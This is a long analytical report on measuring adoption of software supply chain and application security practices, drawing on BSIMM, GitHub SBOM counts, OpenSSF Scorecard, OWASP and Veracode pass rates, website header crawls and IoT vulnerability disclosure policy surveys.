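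Williams and Migues found that the companies had adopted most of the top-scoring tasks for other reasons, years before supply chain security became a concern. Many of the tasks that the recent guidance was written to promote scored low. Some of the nine companies were working on supply chain security to sell to the US government, but even they had barely started on attestation. Interviewees seemed to regard SBOMs and attestations as compliance "checkboxes" that nobody strictly enforced yet.

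Adoption also depends on how many resources a practice requires and how much it inconveniences developers. A scanning tool runs automatically once a firm has installed it. Reproducible builds require a firm to build the same product more than once, which takes time and computing resources, and no company had fully implemented them. Vetting new components slows developers down, and Williams and Migues concluded that developers could generally bring in whatever they liked.

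A practice's age probably explains its score better than its cost does, since training every role is not cheap and still scored 0.97. The scores at the bottom of the table are therefore a better guide than those at the top to how firms would score on a guideline that asks for something new, even if the new practice looks inexpensive.

### Why a score of 0.19 does not mean 19% of firms

The score for delivering an SBOM is an average of nine scores, which must have added up to 1.75 (1.75 ÷ 9 = 0.19). Very different situations can produce that total:

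| Scores of the nine companies | Have begun | Have finished |
|---|---|---|
| Seven at 0.25, two at 0 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 0 of 9 (0%) |
| One at 1, one at 0.75, seven at 0 | 2 of 9 (22%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |

The average alone doesn't show whether most companies were running small pilots or two companies were far ahead of the rest. In either case, the share of firms is not 19%.

The lowest scores are easier to interpret. An average of 0.03 for using SBOMs means that the nine scores added up to 0.25, so one company had reached the first step and eight had not started. Williams and Migues confirm this in their account of the interviews, reporting that the companies produced SBOMs but only one had begun to look at those of its components.

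The SBOM figure of 21% in BSIMM15 is a share of firms, unlike the similar figure of 0.19. If seven of the nine companies were running pilots, BSIMM assessors would probably have recorded 0%. The two studies also define some activities differently. Williams and Migues match signed commits, at 0.08, to the BSIMM activity of protecting code integrity, which 42% of firms carry out. That activity used to be called code signing, and a firm can sign its finished software without requiring a signature on every change.

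### Why the wider industry probably scores lower

Every firm in both datasets had a software security group and had agreed to be assessed. Many were also very large. Weir and colleagues looked up 107 of the companies named in BSIMM reports and found 55 among the world's 2,000 largest public companies. The median firm had 800 developers.

*Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM) Version 9* (2018) states that carrying out BSIMM activities without a security group "has never been observed in the field". This is not evidence that firms without such a group do none of these activities, because assessors did not visit those firms.

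The history of awareness training in BSIMM suggests that the choice of firms strongly affects the results. BSIMM's founders started with nine firms known for effective security programmes, and all nine trained their staff. Mike Lyman of Black Duck told Security Boulevard (2025) that the share fell to about 80% in the second edition, which covered 30 firms, and eventually to 51%. The fall seems to have happened mainly because firms that joined later were less likely to offer training. Among the 49 firms that Black Duck compared in 2023, the number offering it rose from 27 to 31. Since the rate fell by about half between the nine leading firms and the 121 later volunteers, it is likely to be lower still among firms that never volunteer.

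Williams and Migues expect the same pattern, and say that companies less focused on security would probably score lower than the nine they studied. Weir and colleagues are more cautious. They think their results are typical of medium to large firms with a security group, but see no justification for extending them to other kinds of organisation.

Small firms are the main reason for that caution. At a studio with five developers, everyone may read every change before release, but no assessor will record it. BSIMM defines its activities as work that a security group carries out or supports, so the studio would do badly even if somebody assessed it. For practices that a small team can follow informally, such as code review, the gap between assessed firms and the rest may be narrower than the training figures suggest. The same studio is unlikely to deliver attestations or monitor its build system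 without a deliberate effort.

Outsiders cannot check either dataset because confidentiality agreements prevent the researchers from releasing the records. Two of the four people who analysed the BSIMM assessments had helped conduct them, and in the nine-company study one person conducted and scored every interview. Companies had some reason to be frank, because they wanted to learn where they lagged behind others, but their representatives also helped decide the scores.

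Selection bias makes the high figures less reliable than the low ones as estimates for the whole industry. The 88% for automated code review tools could be far above the industry's rate. But if only one of nine leading companies had started to use the SBOMs of its components in 2022 and 2023, the rate among ordinary software firms at that time was almost certainly close to zero.

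## Counts in public code repositories

Confidentiality agreements keep the BSIMM records private, but anyone can repeat a count of public code. Developers publish millions of projects on GitHub, a website that stores each project's files and their change history in a "repository". Researchers can search these repositories directly for a practice, but the result depends on which repositories they search and what they accept as evidence. For SBOMs, it can range from below 1% to almost 100%.

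### Searching for SBOM files

Novikov, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub*, looked for SBOMs that projects had created for security or legal reasons. They started with 26,625 of the most-starred repositories in popular programming languages. GitHub users star projects they like or want to follow. The researchers then searched more than a million repositories with a code search engine and added 198 of them. In each repository, they checked the source code and the latest release for text that the SPDX and CycloneDX formats require.

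Many of the matching files had nothing to do with the project's security. The researchers removed SBOMs from research projects, test files for SBOM tools, SBOMs of other people's components, and files that only recorded the project's own licence. This left 620 SBOMs in 152 of the 26,823 repositories, a rate of 0.56%, or about one in 176.

The rate among highly starred repositories alone may be lower, because the 198 extra repositories entered the sample for containing SBOM text. At least one of the 152 repositories probably came from this group, since it has six stars and the lowest cut-off for the main sample was 35.

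The exclusion rules could have caused an undercount, because they dropped files whose names contained strings such as "lib", "package" or "test", and a genuine SBOM can have such a name. Novikov and colleagues checked 100 of the 620 remaining files by hand and found none wrongly included, but that check could not detect genuine SBOMs that the rules had already removed.

In *Software Bill of Materials Adoption*, Nocera, Romano and colleagues (2023) had earlier searched GitHub's dependency graph for projects that use SBOM generators from SPDX and CycloneDX. The graph records which components a project uses and which other projects use it. They found 186 repositories listed as users. This count covers all of public GitHub and has no denominator, so it does not give an adoption rate. Of the 186 repositories, 46% (about 86) had an SBOM file in the repository or a published release.

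The count of 186 is probably too low. Bifolco, Nocera and colleagues (2024), in *On the Accuracy of GitHub's Dependency Graph*, tested the graph on 297 Java projects and 338 Python projects. GitHub lists the projects that use each component, but these lists omitted the Java projects for 25% of the components they used and the Python projects for 16%. A search that starts from these lists will therefore miss some users of SBOM generators. It can also return false matches, and Nocera's team had to remove 11.

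*The State of SBOM Tools* (2025) used a broader search rule and found 2,426 repositories. It searched GitHub for text that mentions an SBOM tool, such as an installation command in a build script. Some of the increase over 186 may reflect growing adoption, which Nocera's team also found, but a text search can also pick up scripts that nobody runs.

Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli (*Wild SBOMs*, 2025) searched Software Heritage, an archive of more than 324 million public repositories, for files whose names suggested an SBOM. They kept the 78,612 different files that an SBOM scoring tool could read. By their count, these files appeared in 94.6 million repositories, or 29% of the archive. Copying probably explains most of that number, since developers often copy a whole project to work on it, or put somebody else's library in their own repository, along with any SBOM inside.

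| Study | What the researchers counted | Repositories found | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nocera and colleagues | Projects that GitHub lists as users of SBOM generators | 186 | None |
| *The State of SBOM Tools* | Projects that mention an SBOM tool | 2,426 | None |
| Soeiro and colleagues | Projects with any readable SBOM file, copies included | 94.6 million | 324 million |
| Novikov and colleagues | Projects with an SBOM made for security or legal reasons | 152 | 26,823 |

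Of these figures, 0.56% is the most useful base rate because it has a clear denominator and leaves out most files that projects contain by accident. It counts only published SBOMs and covers mostly popular projects. *The SBOM Gap*, by Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, examines which kinds of project adopt SBOMs.

### SBOMs that GitHub makes automatically

Since March 2023, GitHub has offered to generate an SBOM for a repository from its dependency graph. Maintainers do not have to do anything, and the file is not saved in the repository, so a search of its files will not find the SBOM.

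Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, requested these SBOMs for 10,000 repositories, the 1,000 most starred in each of ten programming languages. Every repository had at least five contributors and a change within the previous two years. The researchers skipped any repository whose owner had switched off the dependency graph and took the next one. All 10,000 repositories therefore have an SBOM, so the study cannot show how many owners switch the feature off.

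None of the 10,000 SBOMs met the US government's minimum elements from 2021. GitHub's files never named the supplier of a component. They always included component names, unique identifiers, relationships between components, the SBOM's author and the time of creation. GitHub gave a version for every direct component in 98.8% of Swift projects, but in only 41.4% of Java projects and 29.9% of Python projects.

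GitHub's files fall further short of the 2026 baseline, which also covers the components of components. When a component's version is unknown, GitHub leaves out everything underneath that component.

Bhuiyan and colleagues also ran three other generators on the same repositories: Microsoft's SBOM Tool, Syft and Trivy. GitHub listed the most components in most languages. To check the lists, the researchers used each language's own package tools to work out the true components of 600 projects.

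| Language | Tool | Share of listed components that were correct | Share of true components that were listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | GitHub | 88% | 87% |
| JavaScript | Microsoft | 88% | 80% |
| Java | GitHub | 47% | 38% |
| Java | Microsoft | 79% | 98% |
| Python | GitHub | 34% | 57% |
| Python | Microsoft | 44% | 66% |

GitHub's good result for JavaScript may overstate its performance, because the researchers sampled only JavaScript projects that keep a file of exact component versions. GitHub's SBOMs for the Python projects contained 9,575 components without a version, and in 62% of these cases the developers had listed the component in their requirements file without giving one. Missing versions make it harder to find vulnerabilities using an SBOM. When the researchers searched a vulnerability database for version 77.0.3 of the Python component setuptools, they found two vulnerabilities.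 A search without the version number returned six, and a user could not tell which of them applied.

GitHub makes a software bill of materials (SBOM) available for nearly any popular project unless the owner turns the feature off. The adoption rate is close to 100% if it counts every project with an available SBOM, 0.56% if it counts only projects that have published their own, and 0% if it counts only projects whose GitHub SBOM meets the minimum elements. The first rate reflects a single decision by GitHub, so it is a poor guide to how thousands of separate firms would respond to a guideline.

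SBOMs that developers make deliberately are often incomplete too. According to Bhuiyan and colleagues, Nocera's team analysed 30 SPDX files from open-source projects and found only one with all the minimum fields. In *On the adoption of software bill of materials in open-source software projects* (2025), Nocera, Romano and colleagues also found that only a limited fraction of SBOMs contained the minimum or recommended information.

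### How OpenSSF Scorecard works

OpenSSF Scorecard is a free tool that the Open Source Security Foundation launched in November 2020. It runs 18 checks on a repository's security practices and scores each from 0 to 10. Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues (2022), in *OpenSSF Scorecard*, matched 13 of the checks to practices in NIST's SSDF, so the tool roughly measures how far open-source projects follow it.

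The code review check corresponds to the SSDF's practice PW.7. Scorecard first looks for a setting that requires a reviewer. If there is none, it checks the last 30 changes for signs that a second person approved them. The branch protection check looks for settings that limit how people can change the main copy of the code, for example by blocking them from deleting it. A project needs about one change a week over the previous 90 days to get full marks for maintenance.

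The total score is a weighted average,

*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *s*ᵢ is the score on check *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight: 10 for critical risks, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. If the tool cannot reach a conclusion it records −1 and leaves the check out of the average.

A project can earn points without much effort. For example, a repository could score 0 for code review and 0 for branch protection, but 10 for containing no precompiled programs and 10 for having a licence. The first three checks each have a weight of 7.5 and the licence check has a weight of 2.5, so the weighted average is (75 + 25) / 25 = 4.

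*Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports a median security score of 3.9 for projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a large open-source non-profit, and 2.9 for research software. The Open Source Security Foundation recommends a score of 7, according to *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025).

### Adoption rates on npm and PyPI

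The main registries where developers share reusable packages of code are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) has the most recent large count, with Scorecard results for 146,951 npm repositories. In May 2022, Zahan and colleagues collected results for about 832,000 npm packages and 191,000 PyPI packages. The table gives the share that scored at least 1 out of 10.

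| Check | npm, 2025 study | npm, 2022 | PyPI, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a licence | 69% | 69% | 88% |
| Pins its components to exact versions | 28% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Reviews code | 24% | 31% | 35% |
| Protects its branches | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| Is actively maintained | 13% | 14% | 24% |
| Has a security policy file | not given | 3% | 3% |

These figures are generous because a project that reviews only some of its changes can still score above 0. The average code review score on npm was 1.4 in 2022.

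The apparent collapse in pinning is due to a change in how Scorecard scores it. In 2022 Scorecard gave 10 out of 10 to a repository that had none of the files it inspects for unpinned components, even if the repository was empty. It now gives such repositories −1, and 72% of the repositories in the newer study received that score.

The fall in the code review figure is not good evidence of a decline either, because the two studies counted different projects. Zahan and Williams began with 2.1 million npm packages and dropped those without a known GitHub repository, those that no other package uses, and those in repositories that contain several packages. This left 146,951, about 7% of the original list. The PyPI figures are more than four years old, although *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) still relies on the maintenance figure.

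Scorecard can also miss a practice that a project follows in its own way. Its security policy check looks for a file called SECURITY.md, which should tell people how to report a flaw privately. The 2022 researchers examined 50 of the most widely used packages by hand and found that 11 had a different reporting procedure, such as an email address or a separate bug database. *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects* (2025) cites a higher adoption rate for SECURITY.md of 7%, from another sample, which is still low for a file that GitHub has promoted since 2019.

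### Do the practices go with fewer vulnerabilities?

Two studies that Zahan and Williams co-wrote had opposite results. One of them, *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022), covered 2,422 npm and PyPI packages. Each extra point on the total Scorecard score was associated with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, although the score explained only about 4% of the variation.

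The researchers suspected that popularity explained this. Packages in the sample had an average of 72 million downloads, and more users means more people who might find and report a flaw. The sample also contained only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so it could not show whether good practices help a package avoid vulnerabilities altogether.

Zahan and Williams addressed several of these problems in the newer npm study. They counted the vulnerabilities open at the time, including those in a project's components, and controlled for the project's age, size, contributors, downloads and number of components. This time, higher total scores were associated with fewer open vulnerabilities. The size of the effect is unclear. They interpret their coefficient of −1.4 as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities per point, but on the logarithmic scale that such models use, it would mean about 75%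 fewer per point, since e^−1.4 is about 0.25.

Part of this link may come from how the total score is calculated. Zahan and Williams describe the total as an average of all 18 checks, one of which is whether the project has open vulnerabilities. That check falls from 10 to 0 when a project has ten or more. Ten checks produce a score for nearly every npm repository, and their weights add up to 57.5, of which the vulnerability check contributes 7.5. On those ten checks alone, the fall would lower the total by 7.5 × 10 / 57.5, or about 1.3 points, even if the project's practices were identical.

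Results for single practices avoid this circularity, but they are mixed. The researchers paired repositories that scored high on a practice with similar repositories that scored low. Repositories that scored high on branch protection, active maintenance, pinned components or licences had fewer open vulnerabilities than their matches, while those that scored high on code review had more. A licence file cannot remove a security flaw, so that result probably reflects some other trait of licensed projects, such as more careful maintainers. Code review may raise the count because reviewers find flaws that would otherwise stay hidden.

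The study also measured how long projects kept using a component with a known flaw after a fixed version was available. Data existed for only 15% of the packages, and the average delay was 1,085 days. Higher total scores were associated with shorter delays in the main statistical model, but with delays about 75 days longer in the comparison of matched pairs. Higher-scoring projects tended to update faster if they were larger and newer, and more slowly if they were smaller and older.

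Both studies measured each project's practices only once, so they cannot show whether a practice came before a change in vulnerabilities. The practices may well help, but these results do not show how much. A project's Scorecard result is therefore better evidence of what its maintainers do than of how secure its code is.

### What public code cannot show

Volunteers write many of the packages on npm and PyPI, and some packages have a single author. Scorecard usually gives single-author projects 0 for code review because there is nobody else to approve changes. In the 2025 study, 87% of repositories scored 0 for maintenance, and an abandoned project will not adopt new practices.

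Leaving out inactive projects could change the rates considerably. Only 14% of repositories protect their branches and 13% are actively maintained, so anywhere from almost none to almost all of the active projects could use branch protection. Zahan's team found a moderate correlation (0.44) between the two checks in the smaller 2022 sample, which suggests that the rate among active projects is well above 14%.

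The counts leave out firms' private work. The nine companies that Williams and Migues studied averaged 0.72 out of 1 on security policy tasks, and an outsider searching GitHub would see little of that work. Scorecard recognises approvals on GitHub and a few other review systems, so it may find no sign of a review if a firm reviews its code on a private system and then publishes the finished version. Firms can also keep their SBOMs out of public repositories, so the 0.56% on GitHub does not contradict the 78% of organisations that told ENISA they had begun to adopt SBOMs.

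Project type probably explains much of the gap between public code and assessed firms. BSIMM assessors found mandatory code review at 62% of firms, all of which had a security team, while only 24% of npm repositories showed signs of any review. The npm rate is the better starting estimate for small projects under no pressure from customers, managers or regulators, but it is probably too low for a large software company.

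## Tests of running applications and websites against OWASP guidance

Most web applications run on private code, so outsiders look for signs of good practice by testing the running application. A scanner can check for the flaws listed in the OWASP Top 10, and a crawler, which loads many websites in turn, can record each site's protective settings. Most of the evidence on OWASP guidance comes from such tests.

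### Following guidance and passing a test

A test result is an imperfect sign of whether developers followed OWASP guidance. If a firm that has never heard of OWASP runs a simple website with no login or database, a scan will probably come back clean because there is little to find. A firm that trains its developers on the Top 10 and reviews every change can still fail a test of its online bank because of one overlooked form field.

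Scanners also miss flaws. To detect broken access control, a tool would need rules specifying, for example, which customer may see which invoice, and few firms write such rules in a form a tool can read.

Testers usually classify a flaw by its number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weakness types. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities* (2022) explains that a published mapping links those numbers to the OWASP Top 10 categories. An application fails the Top 10 test if the scan finds at least one flaw in any of those categories.

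### Top 10 pass rates

The main series of pass rates comes from Veracode, which sells application scanning and publishes an annual report on the results. IT Brew's *Despite a failing grade, application security is increasingly passing ‘Top 10’ tests* (2025) reports that the share of applications with no OWASP Top 10 flaws rose from 32% to 52% over the five years to 2025. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) put the share at 50%.

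The 2026 figures cover 1.6 million applications that went through Veracode's platform. The applications come from companies of all sizes, software suppliers, outsourcing firms and open-source projects, but most belong to paying customers. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear. A firm that pays for scans probably cares more about security than most, but it may also submit applications that it is worried about or has not finished.

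The fall in 2026 may reflect a change in the applications tested. Cyentia's *2025 State of Software Security* (2025) put the previous year's total at 1.3 million. If those applications all stayed in the data and 48% of them still failed, a failure rate of 59% among the 300,000 newly added applications would account for the whole change. Other measures improved in the same year, including the share of applications with a high-severity flaw, which fell from 56% to 51%.

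Veracode suspects that AI-generated code is adding flaws but did not measure this in the 2026 report. In Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), AI-written code passed security tests 56% of the time. That rate is for individual coding tasks, so it cannot be compared with a pass rate for whole applications.

Cyentia credits the earlier gains partly to Secure by Design, an initiative that the US government agency CISA launched in 2023. The initiative can therefore explain only the later part of the rise.

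Even an exact pass rate would not give the share of developers who follow the guidance. Write *f* for the share of applications whose developers follow it, *a* for the pass rate among those applications and *b* for the pass rate among the rest. The overall pass rate is then

*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*.

Suppose the overall pass rate is 50%. If the pass rate is 70% for developers who follow the guidance and 40% for those who don't, one third of developers follow it. If the rates are 60% and 20%, three quarters do. Veracode doesn't report the pass rate for either group.

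### Why OWASP's own data cannot settle the rate

Over a dozen security firms and some anonymous contributors tested the more than 2.8 million applications covered by the data behind the 2025 Top 10. The published figures for broken access control seem to contradict each other. CPO Magazine reports that it was present in 3.73% of the applications, while CTDefense's *OWASP Top 10 2025 vs real web pentest findings* quotes a figure of 100% from OWASP's own page.

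The lower figure appears to be an average over the different weakness types in the category. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026), a blog post that repeats OWASP's statistics, gives an average incidence of 3.74% and a maximum of 20.15%. The share of applications with at least one weakness in the category can be much higher than this average. If a category had 40 weakness types and each affected a random 3.74% of applications, about 78% of applications (1 − 0.9626^40) would have at least one. The real share would be lower, because flaws tend to cluster in the same applications.

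OWASP's newer statement that 100% of applications had broken access control is hard to take literally, because hardly any could then pass Veracode's test. In the same statistics, 100% is also the maximum test coverage, meaning the largest share of applications that contributors checked for a given weakness. In the 2021 edition, OWASP wrote that contributors had *tested* 94% of applications for broken access control, so the new sentence may be a garbled version of the old one. Average coverage was only 43%, so many applications had no recorded flaw of a given type because nobody looked for it.

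OWASP does not publish the share of applications free of all Top 10 flaws, so its data cannot be used to check Veracode's 50% figure. Veracode's latest report also still used the 2021 edition of the list, which drew on about 400 weakness types, compared with 589 for the 2025 edition, according to Information Security Buzz.

A stricter test produces a far lower rate. Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino (2026), in *You Get What You Sample*, crawled the 500,000 highest-ranked domains on Tranco, a list of popular websites. They looked for one kind of cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in a visitor's browser. They counted a site only if their own test attack worked, and found 806 such sites, or 0.16%. This figure and Veracode's are not interchangeable, because Veracode's includes many more kinds of flaw and its scanners can examine an application's code as well as its public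 pages.

### Protective settings on public websites

Crawlers can also check for recommended defences such as the Content Security Policy (CSP), which lets a site's owner restrict the scripts that browsers run on its pages. A good policy can stop a cross-site scripting attack even when the site still has the flaw that would allow it.

HTTP Archive's *Security* chapter in the 2025 Web Almanac found a Content Security Policy (CSP) on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% a year earlier. Helme's *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, which used a different crawl, found one on 170,057 of the 819,002 Tranco sites that responded (20.8%).

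Many of these policies do little against malicious scripts because they include "unsafe-inline", a setting that permits scripts written directly into the page, where an attacker's script often ends up. HTTP Archive found it in 92% of policies that control scripts, and Helme found it in 46.8% of all policies. Helme's figure is probably lower because many policies do not control scripts and serve other purposes, such as preventing other sites from displaying the page inside their own.

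Browsers ignore "unsafe-inline" in some cases, such as when the policy also contains a nonce, a one-time code that marks approved scripts. Helme found nonces on 41,936 sites, or about 5% of those that responded. This is a rough estimate of how many sites have effective script protection, because a site that allows no inline scripts doesn't need a nonce, and a badly made nonce protects nothing.

The same gap appears in two other settings that Helme measured, HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) and DMARC. HSTS makes browsers use only encrypted connections to a site, and DMARC records help mail providers reject email with a forged sender.

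| Protection | Sites that have it | Sites with a stronger configuration |
|---|---|---|
| CSP | 20.8% | 5.1% use a nonce |
| HSTS | 30.9% | 6.5% qualify for browsers' built-in list |
| DMARC | 48.7% | 23.6% ask providers to quarantine or reject forgeries |

The last column uses a strict HSTS standard, which requires a site to cover all its subdomains, opt in to the preload list and set a duration of at least a year. About 21% of sites meet the duration requirement alone, which is enough to protect returning visitors.

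Some security headers, which are settings a site sends with its pages, have no effect. HTTP Archive found that 86.5% of mobile sites with a Cross-Origin-Embedder-Policy header set it to "unsafe-none", the browser default. Helme found 163,114 sites still sending X-XSS-Protection, although browsers have removed the feature it controls. A simple count of security headers would include all of these.

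The choice of sites also changes the rate. Zhang and colleagues checked archived pages from 24.8 million web hosts and found at least one misconfigured security header on 54.7% of them. On the Tranco list of popular sites, 39% of domains had at least one of the problems they looked for. Part of the gap arises because 13% of the Tranco domains no longer had a working address. Without those, the share is 45%. The rest probably reflects differences between popular sites and the wider web. In HTTP Archive's crawl, 67% of the top 1,000 sites used X-Frame-Options, a defence against deceptive framing, compared with 30% of all sites.

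The choice of websites matters for older studies as well. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 107 papers that sampled websites and found that 87 had used the most popular ones.

Their 54.7% is not the share of unprotected hosts. They recorded a problem with HSTS on 27% of hosts, but HTTP Archive found no HSTS header on about 64% of pages, so they cannot have counted every missing header as a problem. They also flagged a host if any of its pages had a problem, which would tend to raise their figure compared with Helme's, because Helme loaded only home pages.

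### The security.txt contact file

A security.txt file lists where outside researchers can report a flaw. It is an internet standard, not an OWASP document, but crawlers can count it in the same way. Few sites have one. HTTP Archive found the file on 1.82% of desktop sites and 1.72% of mobile sites in 2025, and URIports' *Follow-Up on Security.txt Adoption* (2025) found it on 1.25% of the top million domains.

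The standard requires a contact and an expiry date, and a quarter of the files that HTTP Archive found had no expiry date. At most 1.3% of mobile sites therefore had a valid file. This fits Helme's count of 9,927 valid files, or 1.2% of responding sites. Only 34% of the mobile files linked to a disclosure policy, so about 0.6% of mobile sites would have both a file and a policy link.

URIports found 84% more files in 2025 than in April 2024, while Helme found only about 10% more valid files than in 2022. The two counts covered different sites and used different validity checks, so neither figure is a reliable measure of growth across the whole web.

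All these rates are poor estimates for software firms, because most websites belong to businesses, bloggers and clubs that make no software, and because a firm can publish its reporting procedure on an ordinary web page. Counts of device makers' disclosure policies avoid the first problem because they start from a list of manufacturers.

### Protections that arrive by default

Report URI's *10 years of watching the web*, which uses Helme's data, argues that protections improve steadily when infrastructure providers can switch them on, and lag when each site has to configure them. The clearest case is Report-To, a header that makes browsers send error reports to an address the site chooses. About 12,000 sites used it in 2020 and 289,021 in 2026. About 97% of the 2026 sites send their reports to a single address at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites and turned the feature on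 for them.

Only 9,659 sites used Report-To with a different address. Across all responding sites, 35% used the header, but the share falls to about 2% when the 361,366 sites served by Cloudflare are excluded. The 2% better reflects how often site owners choose the header themselves. GitHub's automatic SBOMs inflate apparent SBOM adoption in the same way.

Platform defaults also account for some of the CSP figures. HTTP Archive found a CSP on 96% of sites made with GoDaddy's website builder and on nearly all LiveJournal blogs. Protections that each site has to set up itself are much rarer. Of the 314,878 sites in Helme's crawl that set cookies, 802 (0.3%) used the "__Host-" prefix, which is free to use and stops other parts of a domain from overwriting a cookie.

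Report URI, which Helme founded and which sells CSP monitoring, also cites Extended Validation certificates, which site owners must buy and renew by hand. Their number fell from 15,604 in 2020 to 4,186. Inconvenience is not the only explanation for the drop because, as Helme notes, browsers stopped displaying the special label for these certificates in 2019, so site owners lost the main reason to pay for them.

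The rates for nonces and cookie prefixes are more relevant than the rate for Report-To when each firm has to carry out a guideline itself.

### How many firms use ASVS or SAMM

There are no good figures for the share of firms that use ASVS or SAMM. The Leiden survey by Wee and colleagues did not list either standard as an answer option.

The closest thing to an adoption rate is more than a decade old and comes from *CISO Survey and Report 2013* (Gondrom, Morana and colleagues, 2014), a survey of over a hundred senior security managers invited at industry events. About a quarter of their organisations had any application security management system or maturity model, so no more than about a quarter can have used SAMM. The managers rated the Top 10 as by far OWASP's most useful project, and neither ASVS nor SAMM made the top five.

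OWASP's SAMM team collects assessments that firms or their consultants donate. The collection grew from 25 assessments in June 2024 to 68 in November 2025, according to OWASP SAMM's *From Maturity to Mastery* (2026). It doesn't show how many firms use SAMM, since a firm can do so without donating its results, and the growth may mean only that more users now share theirs.

OWASP SAMM's *Benchmark Report* analysed an earlier set of 30 assessments, mostly of large multinationals. The average score was 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 3, where 1 means ad hoc practice and 3 means mastery at scale. Verification, which includes security testing, scored lowest at 1.12. The SAMM team doubts that 30 randomly chosen companies would score as high as 1.44.

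Outside assessors gave higher scores than firms gave themselves, but this does not show that firms underrate themselves. Outsiders did more than 80% of the assessments, which leaves at most five self-assessments for the comparison. The SAMM team also suggests that many firms assess themselves first, fix the gaps and then invite an outsider.

ASVS lacks even a benchmark of this kind. OWASP calls level 1 "the bare minimum that any application should strive for", and a researcher could test a random sample of applications against it, but would need the owners' permission and access to each application. Veracode's pass rate can't replace such a test, because an application can be free of the flaws a scanner detects and still miss level 1 requirements that the scanner does not check. None of the projects in the Leiden interviews used a published framework in full, so complete use of ASVS or SAMM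 is probably uncommon too.

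## Counts repeated before and after a law: vulnerability disclosure by device makers

To see whether a law changes what firms do, researchers can repeat the same count before and after it takes effect. Every year since 2018, the British security company Copper Horse has checked whether makers of connected consumer products, such as smart locks, cameras and watches, publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outside researchers how to report a security flaw and what will happen next. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body for connected devices, supports the work. The UK made the main parts of these policies compulsory in April 2024, so the checks cover years before and after the law.

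### How Copper Horse counts

Copper Horse built its 2018 list of 330 makers from the top ten connected devices at leading retailers around the world. Each year the researchers return to the retailers, add the makers of new best sellers, and remove makers that have closed or stopped selling connected products. They then search each maker's website for a vulnerability disclosure policy. In the latest edition, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026), the list had 491 makers, of which 199 (40.53%) had a policy.

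The count measures only whether researchers found a published policy. Neve and Rogers (2024), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, credited the watchmaker Casio with a policy although outsiders could not open its reporting form. The fitness company Peloton also had a policy in 2025, but answered only 11% of reports within the recommended time. The count can also be strict, as in 2025, when the researchers recorded three makers as having no policy because their security.txt files gave only an email address.

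The count covers only firms that make products and includes policies wherever a maker has posted them, unlike a web crawl. Only about 8% of makers on the 2025 list used a security.txt file, so a crawl for that file would have missed about four in five of the policies.

### From a voluntary code to a law

In March 2018 the UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security with 13 guidelines, one of which was to have a vulnerability disclosure policy. A European standard with matching requirements followed in 2020. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Act in 2022, and the detailed rules took effect on 29 April 2024.

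Under *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* regulations (UK Government, 2023), a maker must publish at least one contact point for reporting security issues and state when people who report them will receive an acknowledgement and status updates. The rules also cover passwords and security updates, and they exempt some products, including laptops and medical devices. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

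Just before the deadline, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a survey of makers. The researchers approached nearly 400 firms, and 33 took part. Some of the others feared the consequences of admitting that they did not comply. According to DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), 19 of the 33 (58%) said they had a public contact point for all their products. The researchers also examined the websites of 70 makers and found evidence of at least partial compliance with this requirement at 24 (34%). Some firms may have exaggerated in the survey, but the gap could also exist because the two groups of firms differed. Makers that were ready for the law were more likely to agree to an interview.

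### Did the law speed up adoption?

Copper Horse added a second, stricter test in 2020. A maker passes only if its policy also gives some information on response times, which the researchers expected regulators to require.

| Year | Makers on the list | Have a policy | Have a policy with timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 330 | 9.70% | no test yet |
| 2019 | not given | 13.30% | no test yet |
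| 2020 | 338 | 18.90% | 1.2% |
| 2021 | 315 | 21.60% | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 332 | 27.11% | 10.24% |
| 2023 | 446 | 23.99% | 9.42% |
| 2024 | 458 | 35.59% | 21.18% |
| 2025 | 491 | 40.53% | 27.70% |

The share of device makers with a disclosure policy rose by about 2.9 percentage points a year between 2018 and 2023, from 9.70% to 23.99%. The 2023 count was the last before the rules took effect. The share then rose by about 8.3 points a year, to 40.53% in 2025, so adoption appears to have become almost three times as fast.

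Most of that difference comes from a change in the list. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2023* (Panesar, Neve and Rogers, October 2023) added 121 makers, only six of which had a policy. Many of the products the researchers found were cheap and generic. Nine of the ten most popular devices on the marketplace AliExpress were smartwatches that appeared to be the same product under different brand names. Among makers from the 2022 list, the share with a policy continued to rise, from 27.11% to 31.08%.

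Dividing the series at 2022 avoids starting the later period from the low 2023 figure. The rate rose by about 4.4 points a year from 2018 to 2022 and by about 4.5 points a year from 2022 to 2025. The law seems to have made no difference, and Panesar and colleagues concluded that the 2025 figures did not show "an accelerated trend".

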